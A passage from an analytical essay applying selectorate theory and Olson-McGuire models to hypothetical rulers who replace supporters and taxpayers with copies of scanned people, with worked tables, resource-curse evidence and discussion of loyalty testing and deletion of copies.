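The economist Martin McGuire later worked with Olson to turn the stationary bandit into a mathematical model, and *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001) gives a short version. National income Y rises with public goods G and falls with the tax rate T, because taxes discourage work and investment. The ruler chooses G and T to maximize T·Y − G, which is taxes minus the cost of public goods. The ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink incomes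 so much that it brought in no extra revenue, and buys public goods until the last crown spent adds 1/T crowns to national income, as in Olson's rule.

Even the greediest dictator in this model invests in the economy if the regime is going to last. But the dictator always taxes more than a democracy would and ordinarily provides fewer public goods. This difference arises because members of a democratic majority earn incomes as well as collecting taxes. In Olson's example, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one third, and the majority earns a third of national income in the market. At that rate, collecting one more dollar in tax would reduce national income by three dollars. An autocrat would lose one dollar of tax on that income, which cancels out the dollar collected. The majority would also lose a dollar of its earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

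McGuire and Olson's model has no challenger, and the ruler spends nothing to stay in power. McGuire states this explicitly in a later version, *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015). Their dictator therefore corresponds to the last row of the table. Selectorate theory adds the rows above it, where a ruler who could be removed buys public goods beyond the point where they pay for themselves.

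In selectorate theory, a ruling group's generosity depends on the number of essential supporters, whereas in McGuire and Olson's model it depends on the share of national income that the group earns. A small group that owned most of the economy could therefore govern quite well in their model. If a group's share is large enough, it takes nothing from the rest of the population and treats them as well as itself.

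Copying could reduce both the size of the ruling group and its members' stake in the economy. Suppose the 300 officials in the invented regime own farms, shops and factories. They lose money when the ruler neglects roads or raises taxes, and they can press for better policy. If fewer copies with no property replace them, the ruling group no longer shares in the country's losses. If the ruler instead seized the businesses and ran them for profit, McGuire and Olson's reasoning would suggest more spending on whatever made them productive. The number of essential supporters would be the same in both cases, so selectorate theory could fail to account for a difference that mattered to the public.

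The usual prediction that autocrats provide less than democracies also depends partly on how people respond to taxes. In McGuire's later model, from 2015, citizens decide how much to work. Heavy taxation can then shrink the tax base so much that the ruler invests more in things like roads and schools than a less greedy government would, to win back some of the lost revenue.

Azfar and McGuire find that a province under a dictator would not raise its own taxes to make up for the dictator's neglect of public goods, even if its government cared only about its residents and could tax and spend as it liked. The dictator's taxes are already so high that any further tax would cost the residents more in lost income than the extra public goods would be worth to them. The result assumes that both governments provide the same kinds of public goods and pay for them with an income tax, so it would not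 rule out volunteers running a school.

### Would the ruler also raise taxes?

In the table, the tax rate stays at 50% whatever the size of the coalition. As the coalition shrinks, the ruler keeps more of the revenue but does not take a larger share of anyone's income, so the table probably understates what the public would lose.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why a ruler who can choose the tax rate should set it higher when the coalition is small. High taxes hurt essential supporters along with everyone else, but a ruler with few supporters can set the rate that brings in the most money and then compensate them from the proceeds, or exempt them. This does not work with a large coalition, because the people who need compensating are also the people paying the tax. Rulers with small coalitions therefore act as "reverse Robin Hoods", taking from the population to reward a few.

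How much taxes rise would depend on how many essential supporters the ruler had to begin with. A prime minister who needed the support of a quarter of the voters could raise taxes a good deal once that support was no longer necessary. A dictator with 300 essential supporters may already be taking nearly as much as the economy can bear, in which case replacing most of them with copies would change the tax rate very little. Olson cites the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire as governments that had reached this limit. In an existing dictatorship, we should therefore expect the public to lose more from worse public services than from higher taxes.

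### Whether patience helps

Olson and the selectorate theorists seem to disagree about whether the public benefits when people care about the future. Olson thinks it does, at least when those people are rulers, and he suggests that subjects who said "long live the king" had good reason to mean it. A ruler who expects to be gone within a year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. That ruler might confiscate a mill worth 1,000 crowns that pays 100 crowns a year in tax, while a ruler with decades ahead would leave it alone.

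In the selectorate model, the public gets less when supporters are more patient. With 300 essential supporters, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example cuts public goods from 384 to 216 units and raises the ruler's share of revenue from 16% to 41%. Supporters who care more about the future are more afraid of losing their places, so the ruler can keep them loyal for less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this contradicts much of the research on cooperation, which treats patience as helpful.

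The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Olson is writing about the ruler's patience and the selectorate result depends on the supporters' patience. The 2008 model cannot show the benefit Olson describes, since public goods there pay for themselves in the same round and the ruler always survives. Real roads and schools take years to raise incomes. The 156 units therefore depend on the ruler feeling secure enough to wait for the returns. A ruler who feared a coup before the copies were ready could provide less, and might behave like a roving bandit until the danger had passed.

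The public also gets less when supporters feel secure. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick and colleagues drop the assumption that a new ruler learns at once which supporters to keep. Their ruler finds out gradually and replaces the unwanted ones over the years. Those who remain become more confident of their places and so more loyal, which lets the ruler spend less on them and on the public. Consistent with this, they find that public goods decline as leaders stay longer in office, though the decline is small compared with the differences between large and small coalitions.

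### What the minimum depends on

The minimum of 156 units comes from the formula (N·r/2p)². If the ruler could collect only a quarter of people's income instead of half, this would cut the minimum by three quarters, to 39 units. Doubling the price of public goods would have the same effect. The formula does not include free resources such as oil. An oil discovery would make the ruler richer but give the ruler no reason to raise the minimum, because an additional clinic would bring in no more tax than before.

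The models also assume that public goods are worth buying. With a square root, the first few units are always extremely productive, so even the greediest ruler buys some. Azfar and McGuire get the same result by assuming that some level of public spending adds more to national income than it costs. This is reasonable for basic order, without which people can hardly trade, but less obvious when a country already has order and its ruler is deciding whether to pay for universities.

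The formula also simplifies by using g for every kind of public good, whereas a real ruler can choose among them. The need for tax gives a ruler reason to provide vaccinations, roads and the policing of markets, because they help people earn, but no reason to care for people too old or too ill to work, or to allow them a fair trial. Two countries with the same total spending could therefore treat their people very differently, and a ruler with few essential supporters would have reason to keep the services that pay for themselves and drop the rest. Even those services depend on N·r, which represents taxable work in the formula. If the ruler could collect nothing from the population's work, the minimum would be zero.

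## What changes when the ruler no longer needs the population's work

In the previous example, a ruler with no essential supporters still bought 156 units of public goods, because people with roads and clinics earn more and pay more tax. The ruler would lose that reason if copies earned the money instead. Copies of one good accountant or engineer could staff thousands of companies as easily as a ministry, and whoever owned the copies would collect their earnings.

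Copying can therefore harm the public in two ways, either of which could happen without the other. The ruler needs fewer supporters if copies replace generals and officials, and has less need for taxpayers if copies replace ordinary workers.

In selectorate theory, the copies' earnings are a free resource, like oil income. Earning them may take plenty of labour, as long as the labour is not the population's. (If copies worked well only when the ruler treated them well, their earnings would be less free than oil.)

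### The example without taxpayers

To separate the two effects, we can rerun the example with a tax rate (r) of zero and free resources (R) of 100,000 crowns in each round, keeping all other values the same. This leaves the ruler with 300 essential supporters about as rich as before, when people paid tax and the ruler collected 98,900 crowns. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not report this case, so the figures come from solving their equations with these values, again without any threat of revolt.

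When public goods bring in no tax, the condition for the ruler's cheapest mix of rewards shrinks to √z = p√g/W. Squaring both sides and multiplying by W gives the total cost of private goods, W·z = p²g/W. Public goods cost p·g, and dividing one by the other gives a simple rule:

public spending ÷ private spending = W/p

Since p is 200, a ruler with 5,000 essential supporters spends 25 crowns on public goods for every crown spent on private goods. A ruler with 300 spends 1.5 crowns, and a ruler with three spends 0.015.

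The challenger still determines how much the ruler has to spend in total. With 300 essential supporters, the challenger's best offer is 300 units of public goods and 133 crowns each, which uses up the whole 100,000 crowns. The ruler can keep the supporters loyal with 156 units and 69 crowns each, because defectors would probably lose their places later. The same calculation for other coalition sizes gives this table, with amounts other than pay rounded to the nearest hundred crowns:

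| Essential supporters (W) | Units of public goods | Pay per supporter | Cost of public goods | Cost of private goods | Kept by the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 463 | 0.74 | 92,600 | 3,700 | 3,700 (4%) |
| 300 | 156 | 69 | 31,100 | 20,800 | 48,100 (48%) |
| 30 | 19 | 832 | 3,700 | 24,900 | 71,300 (71%) |
| 3 | 2 | 8,335 | 400 | 25,000 | 74,600 (75%) |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 100,000 (100%) |

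(The 156 units in the second row match the earlier minimum only by coincidence.)

With a large coalition, most of the money still reaches the public. The ruler who needs 5,000 supporters spends 93% of the copies' earnings on public goods. With a small coalition, hardly any of the money reaches the public. The two effects look like this side by side, in units of public goods:

| Source of revenue | 300 essential supporters | 3 essential supporters |
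|---|---|---|
| Mostly taxes | 384 | 176 |
| Copies only | 156 | 2 |

Cutting the coalition from 300 to three reduces public goods by 54% if the ruler taxes the population and by 99% if copies supply all the revenue. Replacing the taxpayers while keeping all 300 supporters reduces public goods slightly more than replacing 297 of the supporters while keeping the taxpayers. An analyst who tracked only the size of the coalition could therefore miss the loss caused by replacing taxpayers.

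A mistake in counting supporters also matters more than before. The invented regime's coalition had between zero and 295 members, depending on the counting method. Its predicted output of public goods is now 154 units with the head count, six with the template count, four with the controller count and none with the ruler-only count.

### Extra money and missing taxpayers

In this version of the model, the ruler's new wealth does no harm by itself, so it does not account for these results. Suppose the ruler receives 100,000 crowns from copies and also keeps taxing a working population at 50%. The ruler then provides 718 units of public goods with 300 essential supporters and 198 with three, more in both cases than without the copies' earnings. A challenger could now offer more, so the ruler has to spend more to compete. The ruler also still gains from every road that raises taxable incomes.

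A ruler would not normally give up tax revenue just because another source of money had appeared. The danger arises if copies make people's work worth so little that there is little left to tax. This could happen if, as in Hanson's argument about contract lawyers, copies willing to work for very little pulled down the wages of anyone who competed with them.

The minimum that a ruler who cares only about money provides is proportional to the square of taxable work. If copies took over nine tenths of that work, the minimum would fall by 99%, from 156 units to fewer than two. The real relationship could be gentler, but people might lose most of the protection their work gives them while many of them still had jobs.

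The model also leaves out a benefit to the public: people who pay no tax keep everything they earn. With 300 essential supporters, a resident earned 19.6 crowns and took home 9.8 under the old arrangement. Without taxes, the resident would earn only 12.5 crowns but keep all of it. With three essential supporters, take-home income instead falls from 6.6 crowns to 1.4. If copies also competed for residents' jobs, incomes would be lower still.

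### Evidence from oil and aid

No country has lived on the earnings of copied people, but many have lived on oil or foreign aid. Selectorate theorists expect such revenue to be most harmful when a ruler with a small coalition faces unrest. The ruler can calm people by providing more public goods, or restrict the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, point out that these restrictions also damage the economy, because people need information and contacts to do business. That damage reduces a ruler's income from taxes but has little effect on income from oil or aid.

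Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this in a 2008 paper, using data on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They built an index of "core public goods" from four measures: a civil liberties score, radios per person, the number of general strikes (a sign that people were free to assemble), and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They judged whether unrest was rising by comparing the number of demonstrations, riots, strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions with the number five years earlier. They then estimated how oil exports and aid affected the index five years later, controlling for income, population and the index's starting level.

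Oil or aid worth 10% of national income reduced core public goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, but had no significant effect in those with the largest coalitions. The reduction is modest, but many oil states earn well over 10% of their income from oil.

Some of the results fit the theory less well. It predicts that free resources should make no difference when unrest is falling. Aid did have almost no effect then, but the estimated effect of oil was no smaller than when unrest was rising. According to a note in the paper, health measures also did not depend as strongly on free resources. The regressions are therefore better evidence on whether rulers allow people to organise than on whether they build clinics. They are only indirect evidence for the table above, which leaves out revolt and predicts that all kinds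 of public goods would shrink.

Oil's effect on politics is disputed. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, but countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. They found no sign that oil or other resources made countries less democratic.

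*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran the analysis on the same data and found that the result depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. Before then, a handful of international companies had kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so those countries' governments had much less free revenue than one would expect from their oil reserves.

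Under this explanation, the danger from copies depends on who owns them. If a foreign company owned the templates and the data centres and kept most of the earnings, the ruler would gain little from them and would still need taxpayers. The danger would increase if the ruler seized the company, as many governments did with oil companies.

Comparing each country with itself over time removes the permanent differences between countries, but much of the variation that remains may be errors in the data, which could hide a real effect. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg 2026) checked whether this explains Haber and Menaldo's result. Their method shrinks the link between resource revenue and democracy to 24% of its size in a simple comparison. Resource revenue changes so slowly that, unless errors in measuring it are very persistent, at least two thirds of its remaining variation must be real.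 Correcting for the other third would restore the link to little more than a third of its original size, so these errors cannot explain most of the shrinkage. But Rosenberg used Haber and Menaldo's specification, which treats the effect of oil as constant, so the check does not address the argument that this effect changed around 1980.

Rosenberg also re-examined a study of 97 countries by Brooks and Kurtz and found that countries with more oil were less democratic than others, but that rising oil revenue within a given country tended to coincide with democratisation.

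ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits in Guyana in 2015, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. After the discovery, the government delayed an election that the constitution required, then refused for five months to accept that it had lost. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) concludes that oil did not cause the crisis. It blames a winner-take-all political system in an ethnically divided country whose main parties were never firmly committed to democracy, and notes that Guyana had disputed elections and suspended parliaments long before the oil. Selectorate theory can accommodate this case, because it predicts that free resources do little harm where a ruler needs many voters.

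Mining in India fits the theory less well. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers 2026), a survey of research on extraction, describes a study which found that when the value of local minerals rose unexpectedly, voters became more likely to elect politicians with criminal records. Those politicians then committed more crimes if prices kept rising. India's coalition is large by ordinary standards, though patrons who deliver votes in blocs make it smaller than it looks.

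Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus that oil generally harms democracy, but substantial evidence that large oil revenues help authoritarian rulers stay in power by paying people off or repressing them. The second finding is more relevant to rulers who can copy their key supporters, and it gives reasonable support to the idea that free revenue strengthens a ruler who already has a small coalition. There is much weaker support for the prediction that such a ruler would let public services disappear.

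### How copies differ from oil

Oil can pay for a police force, but even the richest oil ruler needs people to patrol the streets, command the troops, run the ministries and watch one another, and some of them are essential supporters. Copies could do this work as well as earn the money. In the table, oil moves a ruler from taxes to free resources but leaves the coalition much as it was, whereas copies could change both the source of revenue and the coalition. Evidence from oil states may therefore understate what copies would do, and it doesn't cover the cases in the bottom rows.

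Copies would also compete with human workers more directly than natural resources do. After the Netherlands found large gas deposits in 1959, income from exports pushed up its currency until other Dutch goods became hard to sell abroad, an effect economists call "Dutch disease". According to Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers, a resource boom can also shrink manufacturing by drawing its workers into the new industry. Copies would not need to draw workers from other industries, but they would sell many of the services that people now sell, such as accounting.

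Some differences between oil wells and data centres favour the public. An oil well can keep producing with little outside help, but data centres need chips, electricity and repairs, so the ruler might depend on suppliers and engineers whom an oil ruler could ignore. But these people gain influence only over their own treatment. The seven people at the machines in the invented regime, for example, could insist on good pay without asking for better schools in a distant province.

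The ruler would still have to buy whatever made the copies productive, such as power stations, cables, cooling systems and roads to the data centres. Some of this spending would also help the public, since a stable power grid can light homes as well as run computers, and an army that defends a data centre from invaders also defends the nearest town. But the ruler could run a private line from the power station to the machines, and in a shortage would have reason to cut off the homes first. The ruler would also have less reason to provide clean water, vaccinations or primary schools, because the copies don't need them.

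Mining shows when such an industry benefits the people around it. Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers report newer studies that found gains close to mines, which economists had long regarded as enclaves with few links to the rest of the economy. A gold mine in Peru raised local employment and incomes, and African districts with new large mines became brighter at night, a common sign of rising living standards, although other districts did not. In India, women living near mines that employed many women reported fewer obstacles to getting health care. One important reason was a law requiring mining companies to reinvest a fixed share of their profits in local communities.

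Most of these gains came through jobs, local purchases and shared profits. An industry staffed by copies would offer few jobs, since only 36 people worked on the machines in the invented regime. Local purchases might help a few suppliers. Profit-sharing could work as well as it does with a mine, but only if somebody made the ruler share.

### Arguments that states will stop needing people

Several recent writers argue that AI could remove governments' reasons to look after their citizens, and most of their reasoning would apply equally to copied people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed earlier, bases this argument on states' reliance on labour and taxes. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, reaches a similar conclusion from history. Rulers in Europe and North America needed large armies of willing soldiers and, later, educated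 workers for industry. Extending the vote was one way to get them, and European countries passed most of their laws on universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Automated weapons and workers would remove both needs.

The online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* also explains how ordinary people lose their bargaining power. A strike works because it stops production. If people's work accounts for only a small part of production, a strike does the government little harm, even if every worker joins it. The essay suggests judging a country by how far the state depends on widely shared labour and taxes, and by how many people must cooperate before it can use force. These two measures correspond fairly closely to the two effects separated above, taxable work and essential supporters.

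The calculations suggest, however, that a state that no longer needs its people's work will not necessarily neglect them. With 5,000 essential supporters, public goods fell only from 611 units to 463 when copies replaced the taxpayers. So a democracy could in principle fund itself from the copies' earnings and still provide good public services, if voters could still remove the government.

Von Knebel would reply that elites who gain nothing from citizens' work may decide that democracy is no longer worth keeping. The model supports this worry. A ruler who cuts the coalition from 5,000 to 300 gains about 14,300 crowns a round when the population pays taxes, and about 44,400 when copies supply the revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith likewise expect leaders with plentiful free resources to have very strong incentives to shrink their coalitions. A ruler who tried this might still fail, because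 the supporters facing removal would have good reason to resist.

The essay on democracy and AI acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, and von Knebel finds little evidence that rulers conceded it because they feared armed citizens. If rulers' need for workers and soldiers was only one cause among several, the end of that need might do less damage than these arguments suggest. One reader of the essay objects that publicity campaigns and manipulated legislation already count for far more than a single vote. If so, ordinary people have less influence to lose. Von Knebel adds that cheap autonomous weapons could spread beyond governments, which would give rulers a new reason to keep people content but would also put such weapons in dangerous hands.

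Perhaps the most hopeful objection is that a ruler made rich by machines could afford to be generous. Von Knebel notes that Gulf monarchies provide basic services to consolidate their power, and thinks automated autocracies might do the same and become very stable as a result. The model partly supports this. If prices stay the same, public goods rise in proportion to the copies' earnings, so a ruler who had three essential supporters and became 100 times richer would provide 188 units, slightly more than the 176 that the taxed population received. Those goods would cost the ruler less than 0.5% of revenue. But the ruler in the model buys them only because the three supporters want them too, and supporters who were copies might prefer faster computers to hospitals.

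## Whether copied supporters are cheap and reliable

When copies earned all the revenue, the ruler with three essential supporters kept 74,600 crowns a round, but only because the selectorate (S) had 10,000 members, so a supporter who defected would almost certainly lose their place later. If only copies can do the essential jobs, however, the selectorate may be no larger than the number of suitable templates, which could be in the thousands or as low as three.

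### Spare templates make loyalty cheaper

Only the selectorate changes in the following table. W stays at three, the copies earn 100,000 crowns a round and nobody pays tax. The figures again come from solving Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equations.

| Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | Pay per supporter | Units of public goods | Kept by the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
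| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8,335 | 1.9 | 74,600 |
| 30 | 10% | 9,226 | 2.1 | 71,900 |
| 6 | 50% | 14,741 | 3.3 | 55,100 |
| 3 | 100% | 32,841 | 7.4 | 0 |

In the last row, a challenger has nobody else to choose, so defectors cannot lose their places and the ruler has to match the challenger's offer in full. Most of the ruler's gain comes from the first few spares. Increasing the number of suitable templates from three to 30 is worth 71,900 crowns a round, and increasing it from 30 to 10,000 adds only 2,700. A ruler would therefore want to store many scans and use few of them, though a few dozen stored scans would be enough.

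Scarcity makes the templates rich but does very little for the public, because cash is still the cheapest way to please three people. Pay per supporter roughly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, while public goods stay below eight units. Scarcity would help the public much more if the coalition were larger. If the ruler had 300 essential supporters and no possible replacements, the same equations would give 300 units of public goods instead of 156.

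Stored copies of supporters reduce what a ruler must pay the current ones only if a challenger could use the copies too. Supporters stay loyal because they fear that the next ruler will replace them with others from the archive. If the ruler set the archive to erase itself when the regime fell, the next ruler would have to keep the present supporters. Knowing this, they could demand far more from the current ruler. The ruler would therefore pay less by leaving the archive intact for a successor.

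The prices in the table apply to supporters the ruler could replace eventually but not in time, because a supporter would not be essential if a spare could take over at once.

### What a copy would want

The model measures rewards in crowns, but a copy has no use for many of the things people buy, such as houses and food. It needs a computer to run on, so obvious rewards include a faster machine, a promise to keep it running, or more copies of itself. It might also want money for the original's children. A ruler who owns the data centres could easily provide most of this, but so could a challenger who obtained the access keys. A copy about to be deleted would find it hard to refuse a challenger's offer of another year.

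How much the ruler must provide also depends on whether copies of the same template want separate rewards. In the hypothetical regime, copies of the general fill 110 army posts. The ruler would need 110 fast machines if each copy wanted its own, but a single guarantee would satisfy them all if they cared only that some copy of the general survived.

Some people might want better hospitals more than any private reward from the ruler. The model would give a very different result if everyone in the selectorate cared only about public goods. A challenger would offer to spend the whole 100,000 crowns on them, which buys 500 units. Defectors would lose nothing if they were not in the next coalition, because public goods reach everyone. The ruler would therefore have to provide all 500 units and keep nothing, even if only three supporters were essential.

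In the standard model everyone has the same tastes, which rules this out. That is a fair simplification for human supporters, since a ruler has to take the generals and party bosses the country has. A ruler who staffs the state with copies of a few templates can choose their tastes as well as their skills, and has good reason to avoid scanning anyone public-spirited. The best template for the ruler would be someone who wants few things, all of them private goods.

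In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them, which would settle their price in advance. A copy would know that it starts with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer pay to stay alive. A general could similarly agree, before the scan, that each copy will serve for a year and then stop. But Hanson has in mind a market with property rights, which copies would need partly to stop others from enslaving them. In a dictatorship, the ruler who makes the agreement also controls the courts that would enforce it.

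### Supporters the ruler can delete

Selectorate theory normally assumes that a ruler's present supporters are sure of their places. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, the political scientist Tamar Zeilberger points out that this assumption fits many dictatorships badly. Stalin and Mao purged their parties, and Saddam Hussein turned on nearly all of his closest supporters. In the 1970s, factions on Ethiopia's ruling council, the Derg, jailed and executed one another until few of its main founders were left.

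Zeilberger therefore solves the model again for supporters who are as unsure of the ruler as of the challenger. These supporters give up no security by defecting, so the ruler has to match the challenger's best offer and keeps no discretionary resources. In the taxed example with 300 essential supporters, the ruler would have to provide 499 units of public goods instead of 384 and lose 15,500 crowns a round. With three copied supporters, the ruler would lose all 74,600 crowns, and the public would gain between five and six units.

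Copies seem likely to feel this kind of uncertainty, since a ruler can delete one in a second without an arrest or a trial. Zeilberger says real cases fall between complete security and complete uncertainty. If the ruler with 30 suitable templates has three supporters, each with an even chance of keeping their place after the present round, the equations give the ruler 48,500 crowns instead of 71,900. If that chance were one in ten, the same as under a challenger, the ruler would keep nothing.

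Only arbitrary deletion has this effect. If the ruler deleted only plotters, loyal copies would be safe and disloyal ones would have more to fear. The model leaves this out because every plot in it that attracts a defector succeeds. Zeilberger also recognises that a ruler who gives up repression may embolden challengers. It is hard for the ruler to convince supporters that only the disloyal will be deleted, because the ruler alone decides what counts as disloyal.

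Supporters who expect to survive a purge may welcome it. Zeilberger reasons that the ruler has to pay the remaining supporters more, which gives them a reason to permit purges or destabilize their own coalition. Copies could benefit in a second way, because a clan that got a rival's template erased would also reduce the supply of replacements.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. The argument predicts that purges should bring more public goods, but Zeilberger concedes that Stalin's Soviet Union and Idi Amin's Uganda look like counterexamples. One explanation is that possible challengers there were too weak, so supporters had nobody to defect to. Copies might also have nobody to defect to if the ruler controlled access to them, and the ruler could then delete them freely without having to provide more in return.

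A ruler could also hide purges from the copies. A copy restarted from last year's saved state would not know that the ruler had deleted some of its colleagues since then. But this works only on copies that have not considered that the ruler might be hiding purges, and a good general probably would have considered it.

Very short lives cause a different problem, because loyalty costs more when supporters put less weight on future rounds (δ). With 30 suitable templates, the ruler keeps about 98,800 crowns when δ is 0.9 and 71,900 when it is 0.5. At zero, supporters care only about the present round and the ruler keeps nothing. A copy that runs for one day is close to this last case unless it cares what happens to later copies, so replacing copies every evening could make their loyalty more expensive.

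Shulman thinks that suitable people would accept deletion. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Shulman adds that someone who believed deletion was death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do, provided that other copies would carry on. The survey is weak evidence about generals, and Shulman acknowledges that it did not ask about copies living side by side. Still, it suggests that a ruler who could search widely would find some people willing to serve knowing that their copies could be deleted.

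### Why a ruler's promise needs witnesses

A supporter who fears deletion could ask the ruler for a promise. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modelled why such promises are worth little on their own. A leader needs captains to win power in battle and to defeat later challengers, who arrive at random. Between battles the leader can collect the country's revenue without the captains, and so has a reason to stop paying them.

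In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time as a year), a challenger arrives about once every five years, and every rival brings 30 captains. Each captain wants at least 2.5 a year in return for fighting, so 30 captains cost 75 a year and leave the leader 15. In present value, a leader who keeps the promise to pay them can expect about 100, while one who cheats them and keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives can expect 360. Knowing this, nobody would fight for the leader.

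Myerson's solution is a court, in the old sense of a place where a ruler's chief supporters regularly meet. There they find out if the leader has cheated any of them. If they can then remove the leader at once, the leader gains nothing by cheating and the promise becomes believable. Leaders in this model therefore benefit from giving their supporters the power to remove them. A court that can only refuse to fight the next battle is too weak here, because the leader would still prefer the 360. A leader with such a court could recruit nobody against rivals with more than about 16 captains. Without any court, when each captain deals with the leader alone, the limit is about 12.

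A ruler of copies would be tempted to keep them apart, which makes plots harder, and to restart them regularly, which wipes out grievances. Each copy would then be like a captain who never meets the other captains. A restarted copy also would not remember whether the ruler had kept the last promise, so it would need a record that the ruler could not alter, and somebody would have to guard that record. Copies of one person might make an unusually good court if the ruler let them talk, since they would have little reason to doubt one another's complaints.

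The problem might be milder than in Myerson's model for two reasons. His captains matter only in rare battles, whereas copies running the army and the ministries could respond to a broken promise right away. And if the ruler finds a template who serves out of devotion, the ruler may not need to promise anything. Even then, the ruler must first recruit the people who make the scans and start the copies, and probably the person to be scanned, and they would all have to help bring about a future in which the ruler no longer needed them.

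Myerson also considers captains who insist on sharing power and revenue equally, so that an oligarchy replaces the leader. Because every new member takes a full share, the oligarchs recruit fewer people, 18 instead of 30 in the example. A government of the ruler's own copies might work like this, since each copy would have the same claim to an equal share. Those already in power would then have to give each extra copy a full share, which is some reason to expect such a government to stay small.

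### Ministers who are both loyal and able

Rulers often appoint ministers who are loyal but not very competent. The economists Egorov and Sonin explained this in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Able viziers can tell which plots will succeed, so they know when betraying the ruler would benefit them. Less able viziers are worse at judging this, so they are more likely to stay loyal. The more easily a ruler could be overthrown, the more reason he has to choose a less able vizier.

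Able subordinates may also have more to hope for from the next ruler. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. Armies face a similar choice. According to *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, competent armies often come through a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler unless they face a movement so radical that it threatens everyone in the regime. They can bring down the ruler without a coup by doing nothing while a crowd storms the palace.

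Copying would make the trade-off between ability and loyalty much easier to escape. Suppose that one candidate in 20 is able enough for high office, one in 20 is loyal enough, and the two qualities are unrelated, so one in 400 has both. To fill 300 posts without copying, the ruler would have to vet about 120,000 people, but finding one person to copy would mean vetting only about 400. If able people tend to be less loyal, the right person might be one in several thousand, and finding one would still be quite practical even though finding 300 would be hopeless.

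This overcomes the shortage of such people, but it doesn't remove the reasons able people betray rulers. A copied minister with excellent judgement would still notice when the ruler was about to fall. A good template would be valuable to the next ruler, just as a competent army is, so its copies could expect to outlast the regime. The ruler would also have measured loyalty only in the original's circumstances. A colonel may have been loyal for 20 years, but 110 copies of that colonel may think differently when they are the army's only officers.

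A government copied from one able loyalist could also make very large mistakes. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes losing office more dangerous for the ruler, who then cares more about loyalty and less about competence. Eventually, no well-informed subordinate can stop a disaster such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. Copies could keep competence high in such a regime, but if the template shared the ruler's mistaken belief about farming, every official in the ministry of agriculture would share it too.

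### Testing copies and starting them again

Human loyalty is hard to test because a general behaves well when he suspects a test, and the ruler can run each test only once. Shulman's proposal to put copies through staged situations would let the ruler repeat a test. The ruler could offer a thousand copies of a general a place in a fake conspiracy, count how many accepted, and delete them all. Later copies would start from the same saved state with no memory of the test, so the ruler could use the result to judge all of them, whereas a test of one human officer can't be used this way to judge others.

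Such tests would also protect the ruler indirectly, because a copy that knew about them could never be sure that a challenger's offer was real and might report it to be safe. But a disloyal copy that expects tests will pass them, which makes them less informative. Shulman also suggests inspecting the software directly, but that would require knowing how to read loyalty from a running brain emulation.

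Shulman also describes how experimenters could improve on the original person by educating thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best, and using them as the basis for the next round. A ruler could use this method to select for devotion as easily as for skill. Altering the software directly would be riskier, since Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill.

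Hanson accepts that copies with shared values can coordinate better, but doubts that this gain outweighs the losses. Restarting every copy from one saved version would lose what the copies learned on the job. There may be no way to merge a copy that has learned tax law with one that has learned to run a port. One version would then have to do both jobs, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each than a specialist. Hanson also argues in the Overcoming Bias post that evolution has already shaped human minds to fit into very loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

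Shulman's paper partly answers the first objection by allowing for new saved states after a copy has learned something useful. A ruler could let a copy of the general spend five years at a border garrison, test its loyalty again, and save it as the version for that post. A restart would then lose only what the copy had learned since the last save. Frequent saves keep more knowledge, but every new version has had new experiences and needs new tests. After ten years of this in ten posts, the ruler would have ten different generals, and each might be as hard to replace as a human one.

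Hanson's other main argument is about scale. Organisms and firms share values far more than nations do, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. This is a good objection to Shulman's larger claim that groups of copies could come to dominate whole societies. It is weaker when applied to a ruler who wants copies only in a few hundred important posts. Hanson himself expects workers doing similar jobs often to be copies of one highly trained person, and thinks these copies would coordinate somewhat more easily. This may be the most worrying part of the exchange for a ruler, because soldiers who coordinate easily can also coordinate against the ruler.

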